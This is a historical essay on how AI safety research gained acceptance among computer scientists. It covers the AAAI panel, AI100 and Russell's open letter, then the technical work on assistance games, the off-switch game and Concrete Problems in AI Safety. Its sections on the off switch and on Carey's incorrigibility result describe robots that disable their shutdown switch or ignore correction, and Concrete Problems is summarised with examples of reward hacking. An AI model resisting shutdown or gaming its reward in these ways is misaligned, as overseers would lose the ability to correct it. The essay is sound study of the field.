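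After several months of discussion, the panel met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these concerns suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted attention to return to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". But its members agreed that more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted technical work on how likely an intelligence explosion was and what risks it would bring.

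The panel thus accepted a research topic while rejecting the main reason outsiders gave for it. Its other subgroups recommended work on privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, transferring control between people and machines, and malicious software that uses AI. These topics cover much of broad AI safety, and the subgroups recommended them five years before Russell's first essay on the subject.

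Outsiders helped prompt even this sceptical exercise. Horvitz and Selman write that some panellists saw a sense of urgency among non-experts, and give the book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of it as an example. The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. But they stressed that the biologists had faced sudden advances and a moratorium on research, whereas AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. Researchers who felt this way had little reason to reorganise their field around the dangers that success might bring.

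### What AAAI's leaders accepted afterwards

Horvitz turned the panel into a permanent study, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). Horvitz (2014) recalls in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that he approached Stanford early in 2014 and that the university accepted his proposal in June. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in July and Russell's Edge essay in November, so neither can have caused Stanford's decision.

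Loss of control is one of the 18 topics his memo lists for AI100. Horvitz asks how such a disaster might come about and what research would help people understand it. But he also expects that some of this research might calm people by showing that the outcomes they fear are infeasible, and he writes that anxieties need attention "even if they are unwarranted". He thinks delays in putting useful AI into hospitals and schools would probably continue to matter more than the concerns people had voiced.

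Another of Horvitz's topics, "safety and autonomy", is close to the technical layer of Russell's agenda. Horvitz asks whether a system could recognise that it doesn't know enough to act, and then ask people to help it understand the situation and the goal. Russell also wanted machines to consult people when in doubt. But Horvitz treats this as one safety feature among several, while Russell makes uncertainty about the goal the foundation of the whole design.

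Dietterich was president of AAAI when he and Horvitz signed Russell's open letter in January 2015. *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), which they published on a computing research blog two weeks later, mentions the possibility of superintelligent machines threatening humanity and remarks that new technologies naturally generate new anxieties. *Rise of Concerns About AI*, a fuller article for the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, argues that an intelligence explosion runs counter to what is known about the limits of learning and reasoning algorithms, although a system that redesigned itself might still make significant jumps. Dietterich and Horvitz want computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control even if the risks are "very small and far in the future". "More importantly", they want attention to five nearer risks: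 software bugs, cyberattacks, badly shared control between people and machines, effects on jobs and wealth, and the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem of systems following instructions literally rather than as intended.

The Sorcerer's Apprentice problem is a small-scale version of Russell's King Midas problem. In one example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car drives at 125 miles per hour. Dietterich and Horvitz observe that this kind of mistake is not new, and that many stories of superintelligence out of control are variations on it. They think a system should work out what people intend instead of obeying them literally, and should know when to stop and "ask for directions". Dietterich and Horvitz, two of AAAI's most senior figures, therefore accepted the logic of Russell's argument and something like his remedy, but doubted that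 the mistake could ever destroy humanity.

Dietterich's presidential address of February 2016 moved further from Russell's concerns. The published version, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), lists five things that AI systems in dangerous settings must withstand: operator errors, badly specified goals, cyberattacks, mistakes in the system's model of the world, and things the model leaves out. Dietterich uses the airport example again for badly specified goals, but then sets them aside to concentrate on the last two items. He surveys eight ideas for dealing with these, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs and combining several methods so that one can succeed where another fails. He considers the work urgent because of self-driving cars, surgical robots, automated trading, power grids and autonomous weapons. He repeated the talk in Shenzhen and Nanjing in May 2016,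 according to *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016). A student in the audience would have learned that robustness was a serious research subject for an AI scientist, but not that superintelligence was one.

The first study panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) openly dismissed the larger danger. Its September 2016 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, states that there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and warned that fear could drive AI development underground and impede work on safety and reliability. It called such safety and reliability work important, and recommended more resources for research on fairness, security, privacy and the effects of AI on society.

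The second AI100 report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), came from a new panel under Michael Littman of Brown University and is noticeably closer to Russell's position. The panel wrote that losing meaningful control of AI systems becomes more worrying as they grow more capable and society comes to depend on them. It also mentioned new research on rebuilding the foundations of AI so that systems rely less on explicit objectives, which are easy to get wrong. That is a fair description of Russell's programme. The panel still wrote much about present dangers such as disinformation and discrimination. But people in the AAAI tradition had gone from calling superhuman machines probably impossible to treating loss of control as a growing concern, in the same years that the AI Impacts surveys record a rise in support.

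### *Superintelligence*, Puerto Rico and the open letter

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could become impossible to stop, and that almost any goal its designers gave it could then lead to catastrophe. Senior AI scientists found the book hard to ignore. Dietterich and Horvitz cite it in *Rise of Concerns About AI* when they mention prominent people, "mostly from outside of computer science", who fear for humanity's survival, and they treat it as a claim that needs an answer. But Russell wrote an endorsement for the book and then restated its central worry in his own words on Edge. Many readers had learned AI from his textbook, so few could dismiss him as someone who didn't understand the subject.

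In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute in Boston brought academic and industrial AI researchers to Puerto Rico to meet economists, lawyers and ethicists. Its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that the organisers kept the media out and that nobody could share another participant's statements without permission, so a professor could admit to being worried without being quoted in the press. Bostrom gave a talk on research into the safety of superintelligence, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, which he directed at Oxford. Shortly afterwards, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter and the research priorities, which Russell had drafted with the physicist Max Tegmark and with Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute.

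CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reports that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the open letter by 11 January. They included all three founders of DeepMind, the presidents of AAAI and of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), and the deep learning pioneers Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures when Russell and colleagues published it in AAAI's *AI Magazine* at the end of the year, and the total later passed 11,000. These larger totals are poor evidence of academic acceptance because they include artists, filmmakers and chief executives. The first 70 signatories are much better evidence because they included many of the people whose opinions young researchers cared about.

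Newspapers and websites treated the letter as a warning. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, for example, opened with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, neither of whom was an AI researcher. Someone who heard of the letter only from the press could easily have taken it for another alarm from outsiders. But AI researchers who looked at the list of signatories saw AI scientists first. Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman came right after Russell, while Bostrom was 45th and Yudkowsky 48th.

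### How much a signature committed people to

The letter never mentions superintelligence or human extinction. It recommends research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do", a goal hardly any engineer would reject. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, sat on the sceptical AAAI panel, signed the letter, and then sat on the AI100 panel that thought superhuman robots were probably impossible. LeCun also signed, and later became one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. Neither man needed to change his mind to sign. The list of signatories therefore shows that the field's leaders accepted broad AI safety by January 2015, but not that they accepted narrow AI safety.

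The priorities paper attached to the letter goes further. Its first half covers jobs, law, weapons and the reliability of existing systems. In the second half, Russell and colleagues discuss machines that rewrite themselves, "containers" for systems that might be dangerous, and how to build a machine that won't resist being switched off. They cite *Superintelligence* six times there, as well as at least six technical reports from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. They compare the work to home insurance, arguing that even a small chance of AI surpassing people justifies some precautions, as long as it isn't negligible.

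This arrangement probably did more for narrow AI safety than the signatures. Many signatories may have agreed with the first half and skimmed the second. But a student who wanted to study how to switch off a capable machine could now point a supervisor to a paper in AAAI's magazine by someone who wrote the standard textbook, instead of to a MIRI technical report with largely the same ideas.

Some of the students who would benefit from the letter signed it early. They included Paul Christiano and Nick Hay at Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Owain Evans at MIT, and Viktoriya Krakovna at Harvard, who had helped to found the institute that published it. People who sign within the first days are usually interested beforehand, so the letter can hardly have recruited them, but it could have made it easier for them to pursue the interest openly. Testimony from students and supervisors would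 show how often that happened, but the signatures and surveys contain none.

### How independent the two groups were

The agenda depended on AAAI from the beginning. Russell and colleagues write that the 2008–09 AAAI panel was already motivated by concern for the social benefits of AI, and they call their paper a "natural continuation" of such efforts. They thank Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman for feedback, and they quote the panel's report and a version of Horvitz's memo to show that experts considered the subject worth studying.

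Russell and colleagues quoted the AAAI panel selectively. Horvitz and Selman had reported the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity", and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". Russell and colleagues kept the scepticism about an intelligence explosion, replaced the rest with an ellipsis, and continued with the panel's call for more research. They also left out its advice to reassure the public. Their readers would have thought the panel more sympathetic than it was. One would expect a campaign to use an endorsement this way, and it suggests that Russell and his co-authors valued AAAI's authority.

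The campaign also influenced Dietterich. He thanked 33 people, including Russell, for suggestions on the presidential address, and a grant from the Future of Life Institute partly funded the work. The title of his September 2015 talk, "Toward Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", suggests that he had picked up the letter's vocabulary. But he had sat on the AAAI panel six years earlier, and *Rise of Concerns About AI* cites the panel and AI100 as models for future work without mentioning Russell or the letter. It seems likely that Dietterich took up robustness independently of Russell, and that the campaign gave him money, an audience and a reason to speak about something he already thought important.

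The memberships of these bodies show how much the two groups overlapped. The last column counts only people whom the organisers or *AI Magazine* listed among the early or prominent signatories, so the true figures may be higher.

| Body | Members | Had sat on the AAAI panel | Signed the 2015 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2008–09 | 25 | 25 | 8 |
| AI100 standing committee, 2016 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
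| AI100 study panel, 2015–16 | 17 | 5 | 5 |

The two groups overlap so much that comparing them can't clearly show what either would have achieved alone. The years before 2014 are better evidence, because AAAI's leaders were acting before Russell had begun his campaign.

### The Asilomar principles, *Human Compatible* and the textbook

The Future of Life Institute held its second large meeting at Asilomar in January 2017. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) calls it the sequel to the Puerto Rico meeting. It began with a two-day workshop for researchers the institute had funded. According to the institute, the organisers collected principles from existing reports on AI, surveyed participants about them beforehand, and revised them again in small groups at the meeting. This produced 23 principles. One requires strict safety and control measures for systems that can rapidly improve or copy themselves,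 and another requires that superintelligence serve all of humanity. The well-known AI researchers at the meeting agreed on these principles four months after AI100's panel had called superhuman robots probably impossible.

The organisers of the Asilomar meeting chose and partly funded the attendees, who were therefore not a fair sample of the field. The signatures are a rough guide to wider support. The Future of Life Institute counts 1,200 AI and robotics researchers among those who signed the principles, along with 2,342 other people. More researchers signed an earlier letter against autonomous weapons, which Russell and the Australian AI professor Toby Walsh announced in July 2015. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by the day of the announcement, including 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics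 organisations. Publicity may explain part of the gap, but the texts also asked for different things, since the letter was about weapons that armies might soon use and the principles included superintelligence.

Russell spent a chapter of *Human Compatible* (2019) answering his sceptical colleagues' objections. He singled out the line about superhuman robots in AI100's 2016 report. As far as he knew, serious AI researchers had never before publicly claimed that human-level AI was impossible, and he found it odd that they would do so during such rapid progress. In 2019, then, the leading advocate of narrow AI safety still saw part of the AAAI establishment as an opponent. The 2021 report suggests that his view was gaining acceptance. It is harder to say whether the book caused this, because GPT-3 had appeared in the meantime and many researchers had by then spent several years reading about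 misspecified objectives.

The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook followed in 2020. Earlier editions had defined the goal of AI as building systems that maximise an objective supplied by their designers. In the new preface, Russell and Norvig drop the assumption that the system knows this objective for certain. The first chapter introduces the problem of aligning a machine's values with people's, and a later chapter explains assistance games. No other endorsement reached so many beginners, and none did more for the technical layer, because the textbook presented Russell's proposal as part of ordinary AI rather than as a special interest.

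But the 2020 edition of the textbook came too late to explain much of the change in opinion. The people AI Impacts contacted for its 2022 survey had published at leading conferences in 2021, and very few of them could have learned AI from a book that was a year old. The textbook had also covered the danger before. The third edition, published in 2010, discussed whether success in AI might mean the end of the human race, and cited Yudkowsky on how to prevent it. Thousands of students owned that edition for years while AI safety remained marginal, which suggests that a few pages near the end of a textbook do little to change opinion by themselves.

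### Selman's explanation: machines began to see

Selman, who took part in both groups, gave an explanation of the change that assigns each a smaller role. In his 2015 slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalls that the AAAI panel he co-chaired favoured careful study but felt no great urgency. Warnings of risk "came from outside AI" and had seemed too alarmist. He says a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently five years later because progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically.

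Selman lists a series of events, putting first the fact that machine perception was starting to work after more than 50 years. AI researchers had developed many methods for reasoning and planning on the assumption that the machine would be given a description of its surroundings, but robots could not see or hear much. Once they could, researchers had a use for decades of existing techniques, and systems that acted in the real world no longer seemed remote. Figures in Dietterich's address fit this account. On a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, the best program got 28.2 per cent of images wrong in 2010 and 6.7 per cent in 2014. Google's speech recognition got 23 per cent of words wrong in 2013 and 8 per cent in 2015.

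Selman's testimony is good evidence. He had chaired the sceptical panel, knew its members, and had no obvious reason to play down Russell's influence, since he had signed Russell's letter. But it is one man's recollection, and he took no survey. If he is right, progress in deep learning helped cause both the agenda and its favourable reception. In that case, Russell found an audience in 2015 that he would not have found in 2009, and some of the credit for the letter's success belongs to the researchers who improved image recognition.

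But Selman was explaining why researchers expected faster progress, not why they supported safety research. He wrote that there was still "no consensus on what should be done". He thought AI researchers might agree to ban lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technology, such as face recognition, would be much harder. He thought it more promising to agree on building safeguards into AI systems, giving "Friendly AI by design (Russell)" as an example. Deep learning could make people uneasy, but they still needed someone to suggest what AI scientists could usefully do about it, and by Selman's account Russell made such a suggestion.

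Yudkowsky coined the phrase "Friendly AI" and had been using it for more than a decade when, by 2015, the co-chair of the AAAI panel associated it with Russell, a Berkeley professor. This shows how an outsider's idea can become respectable, and why it is so difficult to divide the credit between Russell and his predecessors. Russell would have had less to endorse without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but their ideas might have gained no more acceptance than they had from the panel in 2009 if he had not taken them up.

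Selman's explanation also fits the years before 2016 better than the years after. In the AI Impacts surveys, support for safety research rose between 2016 and 2022, although forecasts of when machines would outperform people hardly changed. Faster progress in perception may well have made the field receptive to Russell's letter, but something else must have kept support rising after the initial surprise.

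### What AAAI's leaders would have made acceptable on their own

Without Russell, AAAI's leaders would very probably still have made broad AI safety respectable. The 2009 panel had already asked for research on verifying complex systems, and Stanford had agreed to host AI100 before his campaign began. Dietterich and Horvitz could also justify work on bugs, cyberattacks and machines that follow instructions too literally by pointing to cars and hospitals, where companies were about to use neural networks. Russell's campaign may have brought this acceptance forward by a year or two through publicity and grants, but it is difficult to argue that it had a larger effect.

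AAAI's permission to study the intelligence explosion led to almost no work on narrow AI safety within computer science. The panel gave that permission in 2009, and some of its members recommended such research. Six years later, Dietterich and Horvitz noted in *Rise of Concerns About AI* that nobody had done formal work to explore the possibility deeply, evidently not counting what MIRI and Bostrom had written. Perhaps ambitious students avoided the topic because the leaders of the field had also told them that the danger was remote and that the main task was to calm the public.

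The campaign itself may have made these leaders more dismissive. Headlines about Hawking and Musk annoyed many AI researchers, and AI100's panel wrote its 2016 report while journalists were asking about killer robots. With less publicity, the panel might have treated loss of control as an open question that deserved some study, as Horvitz had in his memo. That milder position would still have been unlikely to lead anyone to build a research group.

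The larger uncertainty is whether another scientist would have taken Russell's place. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind shared many of his concerns, but they were selling AI, and academics could suspect them of exaggerating its power. Hinton and Bengio had more than enough standing, and both warned publicly of catastrophe in 2023. If nobody of comparable rank had come forward sooner, narrow AI safety would have received an academic endorsement as strong as Russell's about eight years later than it did. Eight years is an upper limit because the field had hundreds of senior professors, and only one needed to be worried enough to speak.

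## Turning a worry into research problems that computer scientists could publish

Endorsement by senior scientists made AI safety easier to talk about, but doctoral students also needed problems to solve. Reviewers at a machine learning conference expect a precisely defined problem, an earlier method to compare against (a baseline), and a theorem or experiment that shows an improvement. Russell's warning that a machine might pursue the wrong goal did not by itself provide any of these, so someone could find it convincing and still not know what to prove or measure.

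By the end of 2016, computer scientists had three main sources of publishable safety problems. Russell's group at Berkeley had published its work on assistance games, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had appeared, and a growing number of researchers were studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a machine learning system fail. The beneficial AI agenda deserves credit here if people worked on Berkeley's problems or if Berkeley helped bring about the other two sources.

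### Assistance games

Assistance games grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, a technique Russell had worked on since the late 1990s. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores what the machine does, and the machine learns by trial and error to raise its score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches what someone does and works out which reward function would explain it. This suggests that a robot could learn what people want by watching them, and then act accordingly.

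Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in this plan. First, a robot that adopted its owner's reward function would want coffee for itself in the morning. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising the owner's reward. Second, the plan assumes that people behave as efficiently as they would if the robot were not there, which is harder to fix. Someone who makes coffee quickly and silently is a poor teacher, and would do better to slow down and show the robot where the spare coffee is.

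An assistance game therefore treats both the human and the robot as players. Its formal definition has these parts:

- S, the set of possible states of the world
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters θ, which describe what the human might want
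- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ
- P₀, the probabilities of the possible starting states and values of θ, which both players know
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count

The game starts with a random state and a random value of θ, and only the human learns θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. Because they share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although the game's definition mentions neither teaching nor learning.

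In one of their examples, the players make office supplies. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51 and the robot initially considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot then concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, which are really worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that there is no strong preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the human 0.02 in the first round but gains 4.1 in the second.

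The paper also gave other computer scientists a computational problem to work on. Games in which two players hold different information are generally so hard that no practical algorithm can solve large ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game is much easier, because θ is the only thing the human knows that the robot doesn't. Researchers can find the best pair of strategies by treating the game as a problem for a single decision-maker with incomplete information, and the robot needs to remember only the probability it assigns to each value of θ. They could therefore use existing algorithms and try to improve on them.

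In 2016, NeurIPS accepted "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The conference listed it under the keywords "Ranking and Preference Learning", "Game Theory and Econometrics" and "Active Learning", none of which refers to safety. Russell's worry was thus presented at a top conference as a contribution to subjects its reviewers already knew.

### The off-switch game

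*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It can disable its off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the switch. The human knows U, but the robot knows only how probable each value of U is.

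| Robot's choice | Result if the human would allow the action | Result if the human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when it is worth +10 and presses the switch when it is worth −10, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by leaving the decision to the human, which is worth 4 more than acting at once.

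The general theorem is that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain and disappears when it has no doubt. For example, if the action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and -10 otherwise, the expected value is 9.8 for acting and 9.9 for waiting.

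The question came from MIRI. Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky introduced the shutdown problem at an AAAI workshop in 2015. They tried to modify an agent's goal so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before, but they could at best make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley published in IJCAI's 2017 proceedings, acknowledges this work and makes the robot uncertain about the goal. A person pressing the switch then gives the robot information about the goal, and a standard result about the value of information implies that the robot has a reason to leave the switch working. MIRI therefore deserves part of the credit for one of the agenda's best-known results, although Russell's group gave the problem a form that fitted ordinary decision theory.

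### What the result assumes

The robot has reason to wait only if the human is good enough at deciding. Suppose the human in the example makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, which is more than the 2 from acting at once only if e is below 0.4. Since the robot would be wrong 40 per cent of the time if it acted at once, it waits only if the human is less likely to be mistaken than it is. A robot that was 95 per cent sure would bypass a human who erred more than 5 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but they reach the same general conclusion. They think a robot is sometimes right to bypass the human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

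The robot also needs roughly the right amount of uncertainty. If designers make it uncertain about everything, it will accept correction but do little of value, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. The game also has only one decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn about U another way might disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself.

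The main published objection concerns mistakes in the robot's program. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017), written with MIRI's support, describes a robot choosing between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and the human knows θ and gives advice. But with probability 0.1 the programmers have made a sign error, so that the robot calculates 54 where the true value is −50. This faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human advises, because it calculates a value of either 2 or 54, both more than 1. In 5 per cent of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5, more than the human can hope to gain in all the other games.

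Adding an off switch that the robot may choose to obey does not help. The faulty robot treats a shutdown order as evidence about θ, but it calculates that shutting down is not the better choice for any value of θ. If engineers make the shutdown impossible to refuse, the human can get an average of 0.9 by advising the safe action and switching off any robot that ignores the advice. Even this fails if the robot can avoid situations where the switch works. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button", since people need such a button most when other safeguards have failed.

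The Berkeley researchers had already partly conceded the point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an overconfident robot would be difficult to correct, and named errors in the robot's model as a subject for future work. In 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should follow orders for a trial period and check whether its model had predicted them accurately. A robot with a sign error would presumably fail this test. Carey replies that a system protected against some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has others. He seems right, and this seriously limits the off-switch result as a guarantee of safety. But his argument did not harm the off-switch game as a research topic. The Berkeley researchers had stated their assumptions precisely enough for Carey to make a precise objection, which became a paper.

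### Who took up the mathematics

Other researchers took up assistance games. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) combined them with models of how people teach and learn. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restated the shutdown problem in standard game-theoretic terms. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gave a faster way to solve the games and tested it on a cooking task, in which the human chooses ingredients partly to show the robot which recipe she wants. It also noted that value alignment in the real world was still far off.

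The work has continued for ten years. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) showed that a robot facing a human with limited rationality will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026) analysed why watching people is not enough to identify their goals. If the same action would be best under two different goals, a robot that sees the action cannot be sure which goal the person has, however rational the person is.

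These papers would have had no subject without Berkeley's definitions, so they are good evidence that the technical layer had some influence, but not that it changed the field. A theorist can study a robot with two possible goals, but nobody can easily list the possible goals of a person using a real system, give each a probability, and solve the resulting game. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies later applied to language models, also learns a reward from people, but engineers can use it without solving a game.

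### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems* suited the kind of machine learning that most researchers were already doing. Of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain and John Schulman at OpenAI, while Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrate five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

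- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- Avoiding reward hacking: if its reward depends on seeing no mess, it should not simply close its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: it should learn which objects to throw away, although people have time to check only a few of its decisions.
- Safe exploration: it can experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
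- Robustness to distributional shift: methods it learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office, and it should recognise the difference.

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from poor design. They write that people can discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it can lead to imprecise speculation. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah 2016), Google's announcement of the paper, likewise called most earlier discussion hypothetical. A reader who rejected Bostrom's book could therefore still agree with the paper.

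The paper also suggests experiments for each problem. To study side effects, a researcher could have a program push a block past vases, move the vases each time, and see whether it learns to avoid them without being told to. To study oversight, a researcher could reveal the reward in only 10 per cent of episodes and see whether the program still learns nearly as fast. Amodei and colleagues name the baseline for this test, an ordinary algorithm that ignores the other 90 per cent. A student with one computer could start on these experiments the same week, using simulators and games that the field already had. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) reported on the day the paper was published that people had begun adding some of the problems to Gym, OpenAI's collection of test environments.

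Some of the problems were already accepted research topics. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls safe exploration arguably the most studied of its five problems and refers readers to two reviews of it. In these areas, the paper mainly told researchers that work they already knew was part of AI safety. There was less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking, and the paper's suggestions for them were more tentative.

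### What *Concrete Problems* owed to Russell

If *Concrete Problems* depended on Russell's campaign, the agenda deserves some of the credit for the paper's influence. Russell co-wrote four of the 170 entries in the paper's reference list: the 2015 research priorities, a paper on inverse reinforcement learning from 2000, and the two Berkeley papers on assistance games and the off switch. The list also includes the open letter of January 2015 and the letter on autonomous weapons.

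Amodei and colleagues discuss these works only briefly. Near the end, they mention the open letter and the priorities paper among other calls for safety research, and note that the priorities paper covers accidents more briefly than they do. They present assistance games as one of several approaches to side effects, and warn that practical systems are "a long way away". They also suggest making the agent uncertain about its reward function, which is close to Russell's central idea, but they do not cite him for it.

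The personal connections were closer than these citations suggest. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" thanks Hadfield-Menell and two of Russell's co-authors, Dewey and Norvig, for discussions. It cited the off-switch paper in June 2016, but Berkeley did not put that paper online until November, so Amodei and his co-authors must have seen a draft or heard about it. Steinhardt and Christiano had been among the early signatories of the open letter, and Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute.

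The main example in *Concrete Problems* may also come from Russell. Amodei and colleagues write that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may create new ones to earn more reward. The vacuum cleaner in the 2015 priorities does much the same, and that story had already appeared in Russell and Norvig's textbook. *Concrete Problems* does not cite the textbook, perhaps because the story was so familiar that it no longer seemed to need a citation, or perhaps because Amodei and colleagues thought of it independently.

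The stated sources for "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lie outside the beneficial AI agenda. Amodei and colleagues credit two informal writings from 2015 as inspiration for parts of the paper: Steinhardt's essay on short-term and long-term challenges in AI safety, and Christiano's blog on AI control. The section on oversight draws heavily on one of Christiano's posts. Several of them had seen speech recognition systems make confident errors on noisy recordings, an example of distributional shift. Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that he had worked on vision, speech and language at Baidu and Google, and that advances in deep neural networks had drawn him to AI.

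*Concrete Problems* also cites four works from Bostrom's institute at Oxford and five from MIRI in a single paragraph, though it notes that MIRI's approach was more philosophical and that neither group had focused much on modern machine learning. Judging by the references alone, the paper drew at least as much on these two groups as on Russell.

*Concrete Problems* would probably have appeared without assistance games, since removing them would shorten it by only a paragraph or so. The broad campaign may have mattered more. The open letter and the publicity around Bostrom's book had created an audience that wanted to know what AI safety researchers would do, and Olah presented the paper as a response to that public discussion. Without the letter, the same people might have written a similar paper a year later, or published the parts separately under their usual headings. The evidence does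 not support a more exact estimate.

### Adversarial examples

Research on adversarial examples began without help from the agenda. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* that changes too small for people to notice could make a network misclassify an image. Their network confidently labelled altered pictures of a school bus and a dog as ostriches. In December 2014, Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues proposed an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The first paper came out almost a year before Russell's first Edge essay, and the second came out a month before the open letter.

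Adversarial examples are close to an ideal research problem. An attacker takes an image that a network classifies correctly and tries to make the network misclassify it by changing each pixel by at most a small amount. The attacker's score is the share of images on which this works. One student can publish an attack, another a defence that lowers the score, and a third an attack that breaks the defence. They can all use the same images, and none of them needs a view on superintelligence to do the work. The practical stakes are also easy to explain, since self-driving cars have to read road signs.

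*Concrete Problems* borrowed from this work, so in this case ideas passed from ordinary machine learning to AI safety. Amodei and colleagues cite both papers, thank Goodfellow, and suggest that a machine might exploit similar weaknesses in a reward function that another network had learned.

### A map of the literature

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) mapped papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. They used a database at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that groups scientific papers by their citations of one another. They took keywords for the three areas from three documents about AI safety, and found 42 clusters in which at least 5 per cent of papers contained a keyword and at least half the papers were about AI. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each cluster and narrowed the list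 to 13. They then checked a random sample from each of these and dropped clusters in which less than 40 per cent of papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Relevant papers, estimated from their samples | Dates of the most cited works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | about 5,600 | 2014, 2015 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | about 4,200 | 2014 |
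| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 2,500 to 2,900 | 2009, 2004, 2000 |

Reward learning has a range because their main text and appendix give different estimates for two of its clusters. In the cluster with the most work on inverse reinforcement learning, the relevant share is 81 per cent in the main text and 56 per cent in the appendix.

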